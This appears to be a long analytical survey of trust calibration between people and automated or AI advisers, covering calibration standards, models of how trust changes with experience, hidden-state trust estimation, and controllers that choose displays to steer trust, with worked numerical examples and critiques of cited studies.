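*Resolution* is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of competence. Suppose three agents have competences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a programmer's trust in them is 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. The average gap between trust and competence is zero, but the resolution is poor because large differences in competence produce only small differences in trust.

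*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. A person with high functional specificity trusts each function or mode according to its own capability, and one with high temporal specificity adjusts that trust as the situation changes the machine's capability. An operator of the less capable drone in Xie and colleagues' game would need temporal specificity to trust it in clear weather and stop trusting it when rain begins. The dairy operators who lost trust in one component but not in an independent one had some functional specificity.

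People seem to differ in how well they meet these requirements, and the most trusting are not necessarily the worst. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. Participants who scored high on a complacency scale, which measures the general tendency to trust automation, detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but call for more research. An average trust rating would not show this skill. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which reviews research on explainable AI, criticizes many studies for still asking for a single overall rating.

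More specific estimates rest on less evidence, though, because each needs its own record. A record of 20 changes split evenly among four kinds of work leaves only five for each.

A person can make good decisions with poor resolution if they know their own abilities. Someone who believes the adviser is 70% reliable throughout, but knows that they are right on 60% of routine questions and 80% of unusual ones, will correctly follow the adviser on the routine questions and their own judgement on the unusual ones. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) lists confidence in one's own judgement, the task and the available alternatives among the things appropriate reliance depends on.

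### Sheridan's three models

*Extending Three Existing Models to Analysis of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019) takes three mathematical models that engineers already used and reinterprets them as measures of trust. Parameter estimation is the closest of the three to the gap standard. A person estimates a quantity, such as a machine's reliability, and the error in the estimate shows how well calibrated they are.

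In *internal-model control*, a controller uses an internal model of the system it controls to predict the effect of each action. Sheridan applies this to *open-loop* control, in which the controller acts on the prediction without feedback. Trust is then measured by how far a person acts on their expectation of what the machine will do without checking that it does it, which is close to treating trust as forgone supervision.

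*Signal detection theory* separates how well someone can tell two conditions apart from how readily they report one of them. Suppose a programmer scores each code change by how suspicious it looks. Good changes average 0 and faulty ones 1.5, where one unit is the standard deviation of the scores within each group. The difference between the two averages, d′, is the programmer's *sensitivity*. The programmer rejects any change that scores above some *cutoff*. Now suppose the programmer also has a scanner that raises an alarm for 80% of faulty changes and 10% of good ones.

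After an alarm, the programmer should need less suspicion to reject a change. The alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and silence multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The odds after an alarm are therefore 36 times the odds after silence. If the scanner's errors are unrelated to the programmer's, and impressions follow a bell curve, the ideal distance between the two cutoffs is

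ln(36) / d′ = 3.58 / 1.5 ≈ 2.4

When one change in ten is faulty and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the ideal cutoffs are about 0.8 after an alarm and 3.2 after silence. A programmer whose cutoffs are only 1.0 apart under-trusts the scanner, because they treat the alarm as if it were worth a factor of 4.5 instead of 36. A programmer whose cutoffs are 3.0 apart treats it as worth a factor of 90, and so over-trusts the scanner.

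Unlike a count of rejections, the distance between the cutoffs measures trust in the scanner separately from caution about the stakes. If a missed fault becomes ten times as costly, both cutoffs should fall by the same amount, so the distance stays at 2.4. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compares people's actual cutoffs with the ideal ones in this way. It also compares the combined sensitivity of the person and the system with the best they could achieve. If the combined sensitivity is close to the person's own, the person is gaining little from the system.

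The calculation assumes that people respond to an alarm's accuracy, but they may respond to a cruder cue. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, describes an experiment in which participants seemed to respond only to how often the alarm sounded. The researchers attributed this to a simple reward structure in which trusting the automation had no explicit cost.

In *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (2019), Sheridan lists seven attributes of trust. Five, including statistical reliability and robustness, belong to the machine, and the other two, familiarity and dependence, belong to the user.

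### Calibration as lost reward

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, define calibration entirely by results. If G is the total reward that a team would have earned with the best decision every time, and g is what it did earn, their *trust calibration distance* is

T = |G − g|

A T of zero means perfect calibration. Henrique and Santos treat a wrong decision as a sign that the team followed an opinion it should not have trusted.

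They also propose an indicator to reduce T. It uses a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that chooses among options based on the circumstances and learns from the reward for each choice. The algorithm estimates the best answer from the details of the case and the opinions of the person, the AI and the team. The indicator then marks each opinion as trustworthy or not, depending on whether it agrees with that estimate.

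Henrique and Santos tested three such algorithms on data from earlier experiments. In the first, 1,169 people predicted whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. In the second, 1,096 people estimated the risk that a released defendant would violate the terms of release. In the third, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions from 504 colonoscopy videos. The table gives the share of the maximum reward for one group from each of the first two experiments and for all the endoscopists.

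| Data | Person with AI | AI alone | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating, medium agreement with the AI | 64% | 70% | 96% |
| Defendants, AI advice after a first estimate | 58% | 60% | 68% |
| Endoscopy | 69% | 73% | 91% |

Henrique and Santos report gains of 10 to 38%, which is roughly the improvement over the AI alone. The gains over people who had the AI's help are about 14 to 51%. The speed-dating data also contain a real adviser that was right 70% of the time. The people it advised were right on about 64% of trials, so they would have done better by always following it.

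It is less clear that the gains come from better trust. In the defendant data, the winning algorithm earned exactly the same total in all 100 runs, although Henrique and Santos shuffled the order of the cases each time. The totals are consistent with an algorithm that answered zero risk for every defendant. The reward for each case was 100 minus the distance between the estimate and the outcome, which counted as either 0 or 100. About 68% of the defendants in the group shown in the table did not violate the terms, so always answering 0 earns about 68 points per case, while always answering 30%, close to the true average risk, earns about 57. As in the 70% example, an extreme guess scores higher than an accurate belief. People with the AI's help earned about 58 points per case.

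T also includes losses that no change in trust could prevent. When the person and the AI give the same wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, trusting one more than the other doesn't help. In the earlier example with routine and unusual questions, someone who always relied on the right party would still have a T of 16.5, but no loss under Guo and colleagues' framework. Henrique and Santos maintain that T is independent of the team members' individual performance, but in such a case T does depend on it.

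The evaluation was also retrospective, so nobody saw the indicator while making a decision. Henrique and Santos acknowledge this, and they add that the method assumes immediate, accurate feedback and that no single algorithm did best on all the data.

### One measurement for two concepts

Henrique and Santos use reliance as a stand-in for trust, as many researchers do. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts that researchers measure in largely the same way. For example, studies have measured both by counting the times a person follows an AI's predictions.

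Suppose one person believes that the 70% adviser is 70% reliable and another believes that it is 99% reliable. With equal costs, both should always follow it, so they behave identically even though only the first is calibrated. In the release example with a loss of $300, relying on the agent pays only if it is right more than 75% of the time, so the first person would stop relying on it and the second would continue. Experimenters could therefore learn about people's beliefs by varying the stakes, but not by counting agreements at fixed stakes.

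*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* asked participants to judge whether their trust matched the system, but did not measure how well the systems performed. Asking people directly is a problem because someone who over-trusts a machine will usually think their trust is about right.

### Whether calibration is the right aim

Benk and Sokol's wider argument is that calibration is the wrong general aim for decisions made with AI. Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is indeed shorter, but it has no trees to give shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was right, and knowing that the hiker trusted it tells us little about whether the decision was good. The argument runs as follows:

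1. Following an AI's advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker could also wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. Calibration concerns only whether the adviser deserves to have the decision delegated to it.
2. Calibration presupposes that someone can tell whether the advice was correct, that the standard for judging it stays the same, and that the goals and options are already known.
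3. These conditions hold in what decision theorists call *small worlds*, where people can list the possible states and consequences. They fail in *large worlds*, where some of these are unknown or unknowable.
4. People now use AI for many large-world decisions, and researchers often turn these into artificial small-world problems in order to study them.
5. Making calibration the general aim therefore leaves out the harder parts of a decision, which are choosing a strategy and working out what the problem is. People and AI systems would have to work on these together to achieve *bidirectional alignment*, in which each side adjusts to the other.

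A defender of calibration could argue from specificity that the hiker had reason to trust the tool about distance but not about safety in a storm, so relying on it for safety was a failure of calibration in Lee and See's full sense. Benk and Sokol could answer that the hiker first had to realise that safety was the question, and that no level of trust in the tool would have helped with that.

The strongest reply builds on Guo and colleagues. Waiting, turning back and asking for advice also have better and worse expected outcomes, so the outcome standard can include them as options alongside following the tool. And when an AI helps to frame the problem, for example by suggesting that the hiker should care about shelter, the hiker still has to decide how much to trust that suggestion. Benk and Sokol anticipate part of this reply, saying that Guo and colleagues' framework works only when the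 decision problem is already settled, because it assumes known payoffs and an ideal benchmark. This is a good objection to calculating a precise reliance loss for the hiker. It is a weaker objection to the idea that some advice deserves more trust than other advice, since people can often judge this without a complete list of outcomes.

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) proposes checking assumptions and the quality of evidence in the near term when results come too late to learn from. For example, a hiker can check whether a tool that recommends paths takes the weather into account, even though they can't know in advance which path will prevent an injury. These checks don't give a percentage, and the person still has to know which assumptions matter.

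The line between small and large worlds is also less sharp in practice than the argument suggests. Doctors can often confirm later whether a lesion is of a certain type, but the right treatment may depend on goals that the patient is still working out. A doctor could reasonably want calibrated trust for the diagnosis and something broader for the treatment. Benk and Sokol can accept this, because they criticise calibration as a general-purpose aim and don't claim that trust is irrelevant. They don't count how many studies treat a large-world problem as a small-world one, so it is uncertain how common this is.

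The requirement that the standard stay the same is the hardest one for the reply to meet. Benk and Sokol point out that an AI may change its user's beliefs, preferences or goals, and with them the benchmark for judging its advice. Suppose the holiday assistant described by Manzini and colleagues gradually persuades its user to prefer the hotels that pay for access. Its recommendations are then excellent, and the user's trust in it is well placed, according to the user's new preferences but not the old ones. The outcome standard gives no way to choose between the two sets of preferences.

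## How trust changes with experience

Knowing the right level of trust does not make it possible to steer a person towards it. For that, a controller needs an equation that predicts how far the next success or failure will move the person's trust. The simplest one moves trust part of the way towards the machine's latest performance:

T(t+1) = T(t) + a(performance − T(t))

Performance is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The parameter a, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the person reacts. The table shows how a programmer's trust in a coding agent changes from a starting value of 0.50, with a = 0.2.

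| Change | Result | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | 0.60 |
| 2 | Works | 0.68 |
| 3 | Works | 0.74 |
| 4 | Works | 0.80 |
| 5 | Works | 0.84 |
| 6 | Fails | 0.67 |
| 7 | Works | 0.74 |
| 8 | Works | 0.79 |
| 9 | Works | 0.83 |

The failure lowers trust by 0.17, four times the gain from the success before it, and three more successes don't quite make up the loss. The equation treats successes and failures alike. The failure has a larger effect only because trust was already high and had further to fall than to rise. A sharp drop after a failure is therefore not enough to show that a person gives failures extra weight.

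If the agent succeeds with probability p, trust eventually averages p, but it keeps fluctuating because the latest result always has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and so on. For an agent with a competence of 0.90, trust would typically differ from 0.90 by about 0.10, however long the programmer had used the agent.

### When failures weigh more

Suppose the programmer does react more strongly to failures, with a = 0.25 after a failure and 0.10 after a success. Trust then stops drifting when the average gain from successes equals the average loss from failures, which happens at

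T = 0.10p / (0.10p + 0.25(1 − p))

This resting level is 0.48 for a competence of 0.70, 0.78 for 0.90, and about 0.98 for 0.99. More experience doesn't close the gap, because the programmer has already seen a fair sample of the agent's work and the gap comes from weighing it unequally. By the gap standard, the programmer permanently under-trusts the agent.

This habit could be reasonable for someone who loses more from a failure than they gain from a success. But a programmer who also weighs gains and losses when deciding whether to accept a change would count the loss from failure twice.

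### Inertia and self-confidence

In 1992, Lee and Moray used time series analysis to describe how operators' trust in a simulated plant responded to what happened there. In outline, their equation is

T(t) = φT(t − 1) + A₁P(t) + A₂P(t − 1) − B₁F(t) − B₂F(t − 1) + noise

P is the plant's performance, F is the size of any fault, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from data. φ measures *inertia*, the extent to which trust carries over from one trial to the next. The simple equation is the special case with φ = 0.8, A₁ = 0.2 and no other terms. The separate fault terms let the equation account for Muir and Moray's finding that even a harmless fault lowers trust.

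In the 1992 dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (of Lee and See) reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. In the first, faults affected trust over several trials, whether the faults were brief or continuous. The other experiments added *self-confidence* (SC), the operator's confidence in running the plant by hand. An operator who distrusts the automation may still use it if they expect to do even worse by hand.

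Lee and Moray's 1994 equation for this choice, as Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, restate it, is

use(t) = φ × use(t − 1) + A₁ × (T − SC) + A₂ × bias + noise

Here use is the percentage of time the operator spends in automatic control, and bias is a constant for each person. Suppose φ = 0.5, A₁ = 0.5 and the bias term contributes 25 points. An operator whose trust equals their self-confidence then uses the automation half the time. If a fault lowers their trust by 40 points, their use falls to 30% in the next trial, then to 20% and 15%, and approaches 10%. Behaviour now has inertia too, so the operator continues to use the automation for a while after losing trust in it.

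In Lee's second experiment, a model of this kind explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the plant's automation. In the third, operators' individual biases matched their general attitudes to automation, which suggests that the bias term does more than improve the fit.

### How trust gets stuck

What a person learns about a machine can depend on whether they use it. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models this by extending decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a preference builds up during deliberation until it crosses a threshold and produces a decision. The extended model covers a series of decisions, each of which affects what the person sees before making the next one.

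The operator first forms a belief about the automation's capability, on a scale where 1 is the best. While they can observe the automation, their belief moves towards its true capability:

belief(n) = belief(n − 1) + (capability − belief(n − 1)) / b₁

While they can't observe it, their belief drifts back to where it started:

belief(n) = belief(n − 1) + (initial belief − belief(n − 1)) / b₀

Trust then follows belief through the simple update equation, with belief in place of performance:

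T(n) = T(n − 1) + s(belief(n) − T(n − 1)) + noise

The constant b₁ represents transparency. It is 1 when the interface conveys capability perfectly and larger when the interface is less informative. The operator's self-confidence follows the same equations but is based on manual skill. The operator switches to manual control when self-confidence exceeds trust by more than a threshold, and back to automatic control when trust exceeds self-confidence by more than that threshold.

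Suppose an operator's self-confidence stays at 0.70, the threshold is 0.10, and belief and trust both start at 0.90. A fault then cuts the automation's capability to 0.20. With b₁ = 2, s = 0.5 and no noise, trust falls to 0.73 in one step and 0.55 in two, and the operator switches to manual control. Engineers fully repair the automation at that moment.

If the operator can still watch the automation work, their trust passes 0.80 after four steps and they switch it back on. If they can observe it only while using it, their belief drifts towards its initial value, and with b₀ = 50 they take 84 steps to switch it back on. If their initial belief was 0.80 or lower, they never do, unless noise pushes their trust over the threshold. Air traffic controllers can always see how the radar is performing, even when they don't act on it, whereas office workers have to use a photocopier's automatic sorter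 to learn whether it works. Similarly, a programmer who has gone back to writing code by hand has to use the automation again to learn how well it works.

The model can also get stuck at a high level of reliance. An operator who underrates their own skill leaves the automation on and never discovers that they would do better by hand. Trust itself stays too high if the interface hides faults. With b₁ = 100, ten steps at a capability of 0.20 would lower trust only from 0.90 to 0.84.

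Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteuriser, in which faults affected either the automation or manual control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much people used the automation, but this is weaker support than it would be if Gao and Lee had not chosen some of the parameters to fit the same data. The result is also weak evidence for inertia in trust. In the condition where they tested other values, removing that inertia by setting s to 1 lowered the fit only from 79% to 77%, presumably because the beliefs already changed slowly.

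The experiment did not test the low-trust trap either. Every trial began in automatic control, so participants always had some experience of the automation. Gao and Lee demonstrated the trap in a simulation and suggested that it might explain a conflict between earlier experiments. In Lee and Moray's study, trust did not fully recover after an automatic pump improved, while in other studies people immediately went back to using repaired automation.

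### Trust that settles down

In the simple equation, the thousandth failure can do as much damage as the first. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a model in which experience steadies trust. They represent trust by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, and take its average as the prediction:

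T = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight w_S to α, and each failure adds a weight w_F to β. If all four numbers start at 1, this is the formula (s + 1)/(n + 2) for estimating competence from a track record. If the weights differ, trust approaches

p·w_S / (p·w_S + (1 − p)w_F)

This is the same resting level as before, with weights in place of reaction rates. For example, at a competence of 0.90, w_S = 20 and w_F = 50 again give a resting level of 0.78.

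Trust takes a different path to that level in the Beta model. Suppose α and β both start at 20. After one success trust is 0.67, and a failure then cuts it to 0.36. After 90 successes and 10 failures trust is 0.78, and another failure cuts it only to 0.76. The order of events doesn't matter in the Beta model, but it does in the simple equation. With a = 0.2, nine successes and one failure in that equation lead to a trust of 0.91 if the failure comes second and 0.75 if it comes last. The Beta model therefore suits a machine whose competence never changes, which Guo and Yang acknowledge as an assumption.

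The model was tested on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. The drones were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable at detecting threats. To predict one person's ratings, the model used the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model of Lee and Moray's type and 0.139 for a probabilistic model called Optimo.

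The comparison put Optimo at a disadvantage by testing it without the person's interventions, which it normally also uses. A baseline that simply repeats each person's last rating would also be useful, since most people's trust settled after the early trials.

Failures generally affected trust more than successes did, but people differed. Guo and Yang identified three types: *Bayesian decision makers*, whose trust followed the model; *oscillators*, whose trust swung widely; and *disbelievers*, who reported very low trust throughout and whom no number of successes seemed to sway much, at least within an hour.

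More recent work confirms that a single equation is unlikely to suit everyone. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated swarm of robots searching for survivors. Whenever their trust changed, participants reported the change in steps of five percentage points. The researchers fitted one linear equation for periods when the swarm was doing worse than expected and another for periods when it was doing better. They based expected performance on the swarm's earlier rate of finding survivors, so a swarm that returned to normal after a good spell could count as doing worse than expected.

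About 59% of participants had trust that was similarly persistent in good and bad periods. Another 33% were quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, and 8%, or about four people, were slow to lose it and quick to gain it. Equations for these groups had a smaller worst-case error on a second session than one equation for everybody. For the two smaller groups, they also did better than equations for each individual, which were fitted too closely to the first session. A machine might therefore need only a few reports to assign a new user to a group, although the researchers have not yet tested this.

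The groups are less certain than their labels make them seem. In the group that was quick to lose trust, the fitted effect of performance was negative, so better results meant less trust, other things being equal. This is implausible as a description of anyone's attitude, and it may come from fitting several constants to noisy reports.

### Trust as a hidden state

All these equations produce a number for trust, but a controller can't look that number up. Engineers often handle this with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In a Markov process, like the model of company purchases described earlier, the next state depends only on the current one. A Markov decision process adds actions that influence the next state, and a reward to maximise. In a POMDP, the state is also hidden, and the decision-maker has to infer it from observations. A POMDP therefore consists of:

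- **states**, such as low and high trust;
- **actions**, such as giving more or less assistance;
- **observations**, such as whether the person turns the assistance on;
- **transition probabilities**, the chances of moving from one state to another after each action;
- **emission probabilities**, the chances of each observation in each state;
- **a reward and a discount factor**, which set the objective and how much future rewards count.

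Williams, Yuh and Jain left out the reward and the discount factor because they wanted to describe trust before trying to steer it. An earlier model from the same laboratory, for a reconnaissance robot, included a reward. Their 340 participants each played ten rounds of an online game, guiding a penguin past obstacles. Before each round they chose whether to turn on an assistant, and afterwards they rated their trust and self-confidence. The assistant multiplied their mouse movements by a factor between 0.7 and 1.5, which changed after the fifth round. Whether this helped depended on how the person played.

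The model has four states, which combine low or high trust with low or high self-confidence. The researchers estimated its probabilities from the participants' choices, self-confidence ratings and changes in performance. They used the trust ratings only to test the model. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant in each state turns the assistant on.

| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
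|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | 50% | 89% |

With these numbers, how much we can infer about trust from behaviour depends on self-confidence. Suppose a participant is equally likely to have low or high trust, and turns the assistant on. If their self-confidence is high, Bayes' rule raises the probability of high trust from 50% to 0.892 / (0.892 + 0.105), or about 90%. If their self-confidence is low, the same choice barely changes it, to 49%.

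According to the transition probabilities, confident participants mostly kept the same level of trust. When both their time and their number of collisions improved, the probability of this was about 94% or higher at every level of assistance. Trust changed much more among participants with low self-confidence. Those with low trust moved to high trust with a probability of at least 98% when both measures got worse, and those with high trust moved to low trust with a probability between 73% and 99% when both improved.

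Williams, Yuh and Jain explain this by *attribution*, the way people assign credit and blame. A player who lacks confidence may blame themselves for a bad round and think better of the assistant, or take the credit for a good round and think less of it. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the model may be switching between two labels that the data hardly distinguish, because the two trust states lead to nearly identical behaviour at low self-confidence. In the participants' own ratings, high trust did go with frequent use of the assistant. The model also has 152 parameters, and about 42 transitions for each combination of state and action are too few to support a probability as extreme as 99.8%.

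In their discussion, the researchers write that confident, trusting participants very probably lose trust after a worse round with neutral or amplified mouse movements. But the probabilities they list for this loss of trust are only 4% to 6%.

The model still predicted reliance better than the difference between trust and self-confidence did. A common measure of such predictions is the chance that they rank a random case of reliance above a random case of non-reliance, which is 0.50 for guessing. The model scored 0.72 and the difference scored 0.58. The model scored 0.69 when predicting participants' trust ratings. A controller that relied on this estimate would often be wrong about the person it was steering.

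### Memory without a trust variable

It is possible to predict reliance without representing trust at all. In the model of Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, a simulated person stores each experience as an *instance*, which consists of the situation, the choice they made and the outcome. To make a new choice, they recall similar instances and combine their outcomes. How easily they recall an instance depends on its activation:

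activation = ln(Σ tⱼ^−0.5) + noise

The sum covers every encounter the person has had with that instance, and tⱼ is the time since the jth encounter. An encounter one time unit ago adds 1 to the sum, while one 100 units ago adds 0.1, so old failures fade unless new ones reinforce them.

Lebiere and colleagues applied the model to a task in which people looked for a target in an aerial image. For each image, participants could choose an automated pointer, which appeared at once but was right only 70% of the time, or a human commander's pointer, which was always right but took five seconds. The age of the data and the number of sensors helped them predict when the automation would fail. The simulated person chose the pointer they expected would make the search shorter.

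At the end, the researchers had the model generate a general estimate of the automation's reliability. Its average estimates ranged from 77% to 81% across four display conditions, and those of 16 human participants ranged from 74% to 82%. The researchers had used these human data to develop the model, but they left its general memory parameters at their standard values.

The participants' estimates of the automation's reliability were too high, and so were the model's. The model's estimates were close to the automation's success rate when the simulated people chose it, which was between 77% and 82%. The simulated people tended to choose the automation when the information looked favourable, so their memories contained too few of its failures. The human participants may have overestimated it for the same reason. Selective checking causes the opposite error, underestimation, when a programmer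 examines mainly the difficult changes.

The model also predicts that the timing of failures matters. In a simulation, when the display showed only one kind of information, the commander was chosen in 40% of cases if extra failures were spread at random and in 49% if the same number were concentrated in the first third of the session. In Guo and Yang's model, final trust would be the same either way, so an experiment that varied only the timing could help decide between the two models.

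This work gives some support to critics who regard trust as folk psychology. Wang and Pinto cite the reply that many experiments and computational models support the concept, but Lebiere and colleagues' computational model reproduces much of the same behaviour with ordinary memory. However, their model does produce, on request, an estimate of reliability that resembles what people report. A controller would probably need such a summary anyway, because it can't keep track of everything a person remembers.

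### Measuring trust from the outside

Engineers call a state *observable* if they can work it out from the system's outputs over time. Trust is observable only to the extent that different levels of trust eventually lead to different behaviour. Each of the usual measurements leaves some ambiguity about the level of trust.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
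| Questionnaire | The attitude the person reports | Habits of answering, or a wish to get back to work |
| Compliance | That the person preferred the machine's answer in this case | Low self-confidence, time pressure or a rule |
| Response time | How clear the preference was | High stakes, or too much other work |
| Intervention | That the person saw or expected a fault | Greater skill at noticing faults |

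Questionnaires are the most direct way to measure trust, but Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass point out in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction* that frequent questionnaires keep interrupting the task. Asking less often makes the estimate of trust less accurate. In Guo and Yang's data, the typical error rose from 0.059 with a rating every second trial to 0.085 with one every 25 trials.

Response times are informative only in combination with the choice. If a preference builds up until it crosses a threshold, as in decision field theory, a quick decision suggests a strong preference, either for the machine or against it. A slow decision may mean that the person's trust is close to their self-confidence, or that they have raised the threshold because the decision is important.

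Interventions are useful signs of trust because they happen during the work. As Hussein and colleagues describe it, Xu and Dudek's Optimo model infers trust from the machine's performance and the person's interventions, with separate parameters for each person. Attention can also indicate trust. Operators in Lee's fourth experiment monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. But experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent interrupt it more often than new users do, while approving fewer of its steps by hand, so a controller that treated every interruption as distrust would misjudge their trust.

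Even a perfect record of behaviour may not show how much a person trusts an agent. Suppose two programmers accept changes unread whenever their trust is above 0.70. One has a trust of 0.95 and the other 0.75, so they behave identically as long as the agent succeeds. After a failure, the simple equation with a = 0.2 lowers their trust to 0.76 and 0.60, and only the second programmer starts to review changes. Their behaviour therefore reveals the difference in trust only after a failure, the kind of event that the controller's designers most want to avoid.

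Asking the programmers would reveal this difference but would miss others that matter. In the Beta model with weights of 20 and 50, someone who has seen three successes from a neutral start has a trust of 0.80, and someone who has seen 90 successes and 10 failures has a trust of 0.78. The two would give nearly the same answer to a questionnaire. After one more failure, the newcomer's trust falls to 0.53 and the experienced user's to 0.76. To predict what either will do next, a controller has to estimate both their level of trust and how much experience it is based on.

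## Choosing what the machine shows in order to steer trust

A controller can use an estimate of a person's trust to choose what the machine shows or does next. It predicts the person's response to each available option, chooses the option that best serves its objective, observes the response, updates the estimate and repeats the process. Whether such steering is acceptable is a separate question from whether it works.

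Suppose a coding agent can present each change with either a one-line summary or a detailed report, and a controller chooses between them to save the programmer time. With the summary, a programmer whose trust is high accepts the change at once, while one whose trust is low spends 20 minutes reviewing it. With the report, either programmer spends 6 minutes. If the controller estimates a 60% chance that trust is high, the summary would take 0.4 × 20, or 8 minutes on average, so it chooses the report. The programmer reads the report and accepts the change, which raises the estimate to 80%. The summary would now take only 4 minutes on average, so the controller uses it for the next change. The controller chooses the summary whenever its estimate is above 70%, because the summary then takes less than 6 minutes on average.

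This controller looks only one change ahead. If detailed reports also built trust, a controller that looked further ahead might show a few more of them to save time later. Both controllers would encourage the programmer to accept faulty changes, because the objective counts only minutes. A designer can add a penalty for faults to the objective, but must then decide how many minutes a fault should count as.

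### A robot scout with three levels of transparency

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built an early controller of this kind and tested it with people. Participants in their online game searched 15 buildings in each of three missions and tried to finish as fast as possible. Half of the buildings, chosen at random, contained gunmen. Before entering each building, participants chose light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. A simulated robot surveyed each building first and recommended which armour to wear. It was right 70% of the time, but participants did not know this.

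The robot's report had three levels of transparency:

- **low:** whether the robot had detected gunmen, and which armour it recommended;
- **medium:** the same information, with a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had registered;
- **high:** all of this, with seven thermal images from inside the building.

In the first study, each participant completed one mission at each level. Akash and colleagues removed 25 people with unusually slow responses and fitted a partially observable Markov decision process to the data from the remaining 196. The model has two hidden states, trust and workload, each either high or low. The controller infers trust from whether the person follows the recommendation, and workload from how long they take to respond.

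After each response, the controller updates its belief about the person:

new belief(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief(s)

The sum over every state s the person might have been in gives the predicted probability that they are now in state s′, given a. Here a combines the recommendation, the transparency level and whether the previous recommendation was right. Multiplying by the first factor gives more weight to states that make the observed response o likely. Finally, the controller rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

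In the fitted model of Akash and colleagues, a person with high trust follows the recommendation 97.9% of the time and a person with low trust 0.3% of the time. Suppose the model predicts an 80% chance that a person has high trust. If the person refuses the recommendation, the update lowers this chance to about 8%. If they follow it, the chance rises to 99.9%. A single response therefore almost determines the trust estimate, and "high trust" in this model means little more than following the current recommendation. In the penguin game, by contrast, a player with low self-confidence revealed almost nothing about their trust by turning on the assistant.

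The controller's objective combines two penalties, both in seconds. The first is the time lost to the choice of armour, including any recovery from injury, and the second is the response time. Akash and colleagues gave the first penalty a weight of 0.50, 0.91 or 0.95 and the second the remainder. At 0.50, the two penalties count equally. At 0.91, a second lost to armour or injury counts about ten times as much as a second of response time, and at 0.95 it counts 19 times as much. Equal weights most directly match the participants' goal of finishing quickly, while the higher weights on the first penalty suit a designer who cares more about correct decisions.

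To keep the computation manageable, the controller plans as if the person's state will be known exactly after the next step. As a result, it never chooses a display just to find out how much someone trusts the robot. This simplification probably does little harm here, because the next response reveals the state almost completely.

### The right level of trust in the robot

We can calculate how a participant should have responded from the numbers in the game. The building is safe with probability 0.7 after a recommendation of light armour, and contains gunmen with probability 0.7 after a recommendation of heavy armour. The table gives the average time per building.

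| Recommendation | Follow it | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 23 = 17 seconds |

Someone with no other evidence should therefore wear heavy armour everywhere, which takes 7 seconds per building. Always following the robot takes 8 on average, and always refusing takes 12. Compared with heavy armour, light armour saves 4 seconds in a safe building and adds 16 in a dangerous one, so it is worth wearing only when the building is more than 80% likely to be safe. The robot's recommendation alone never raises the probability of safety that high.

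No single level of trust describes this behaviour, because the person should believe throughout that the robot is right 70% of the time, yet follow all of its recommendations of heavy armour and none of its recommendations of light armour. The controller would estimate that the person lost trust in the robot whenever it recommended light armour and regained trust whenever it recommended heavy armour.

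In the fitted model, people had a more than 91% chance of moving to or staying in high trust when the robot recommended heavy armour. Akash and colleagues call this over-trust because the robot was only 70% reliable, though they also attribute it to caution. By the outcome standard it was not over-trust, because without further evidence each recommendation of heavy armour was worth following.

The same arithmetic limits how much the thermal images can help. A participant who always knew whether gunmen were present would need 5 seconds per building on average, 2 fewer than someone who wore heavy armour everywhere. But in the model, average response time rises from 0.7 seconds at low workload to 3.0 at high workload. If studying the images moved someone who always wore heavy armour from low to high workload, the extra 2.3 seconds would outweigh the 2 saved, even if the images were infallible.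 Participants who tended to follow the robot had a little more to gain.

The controller never showed the images when the weights were equal, but with weights of 0.91 and 0.95 it showed them when trust was very likely to be high. In most situations the images were the display most likely to move a person from high to low trust, so the controller was using transparency to reduce trust. This is contrary to the common expectation that people will trust a machine more if it shows them more.

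### What the adaptive displays achieved

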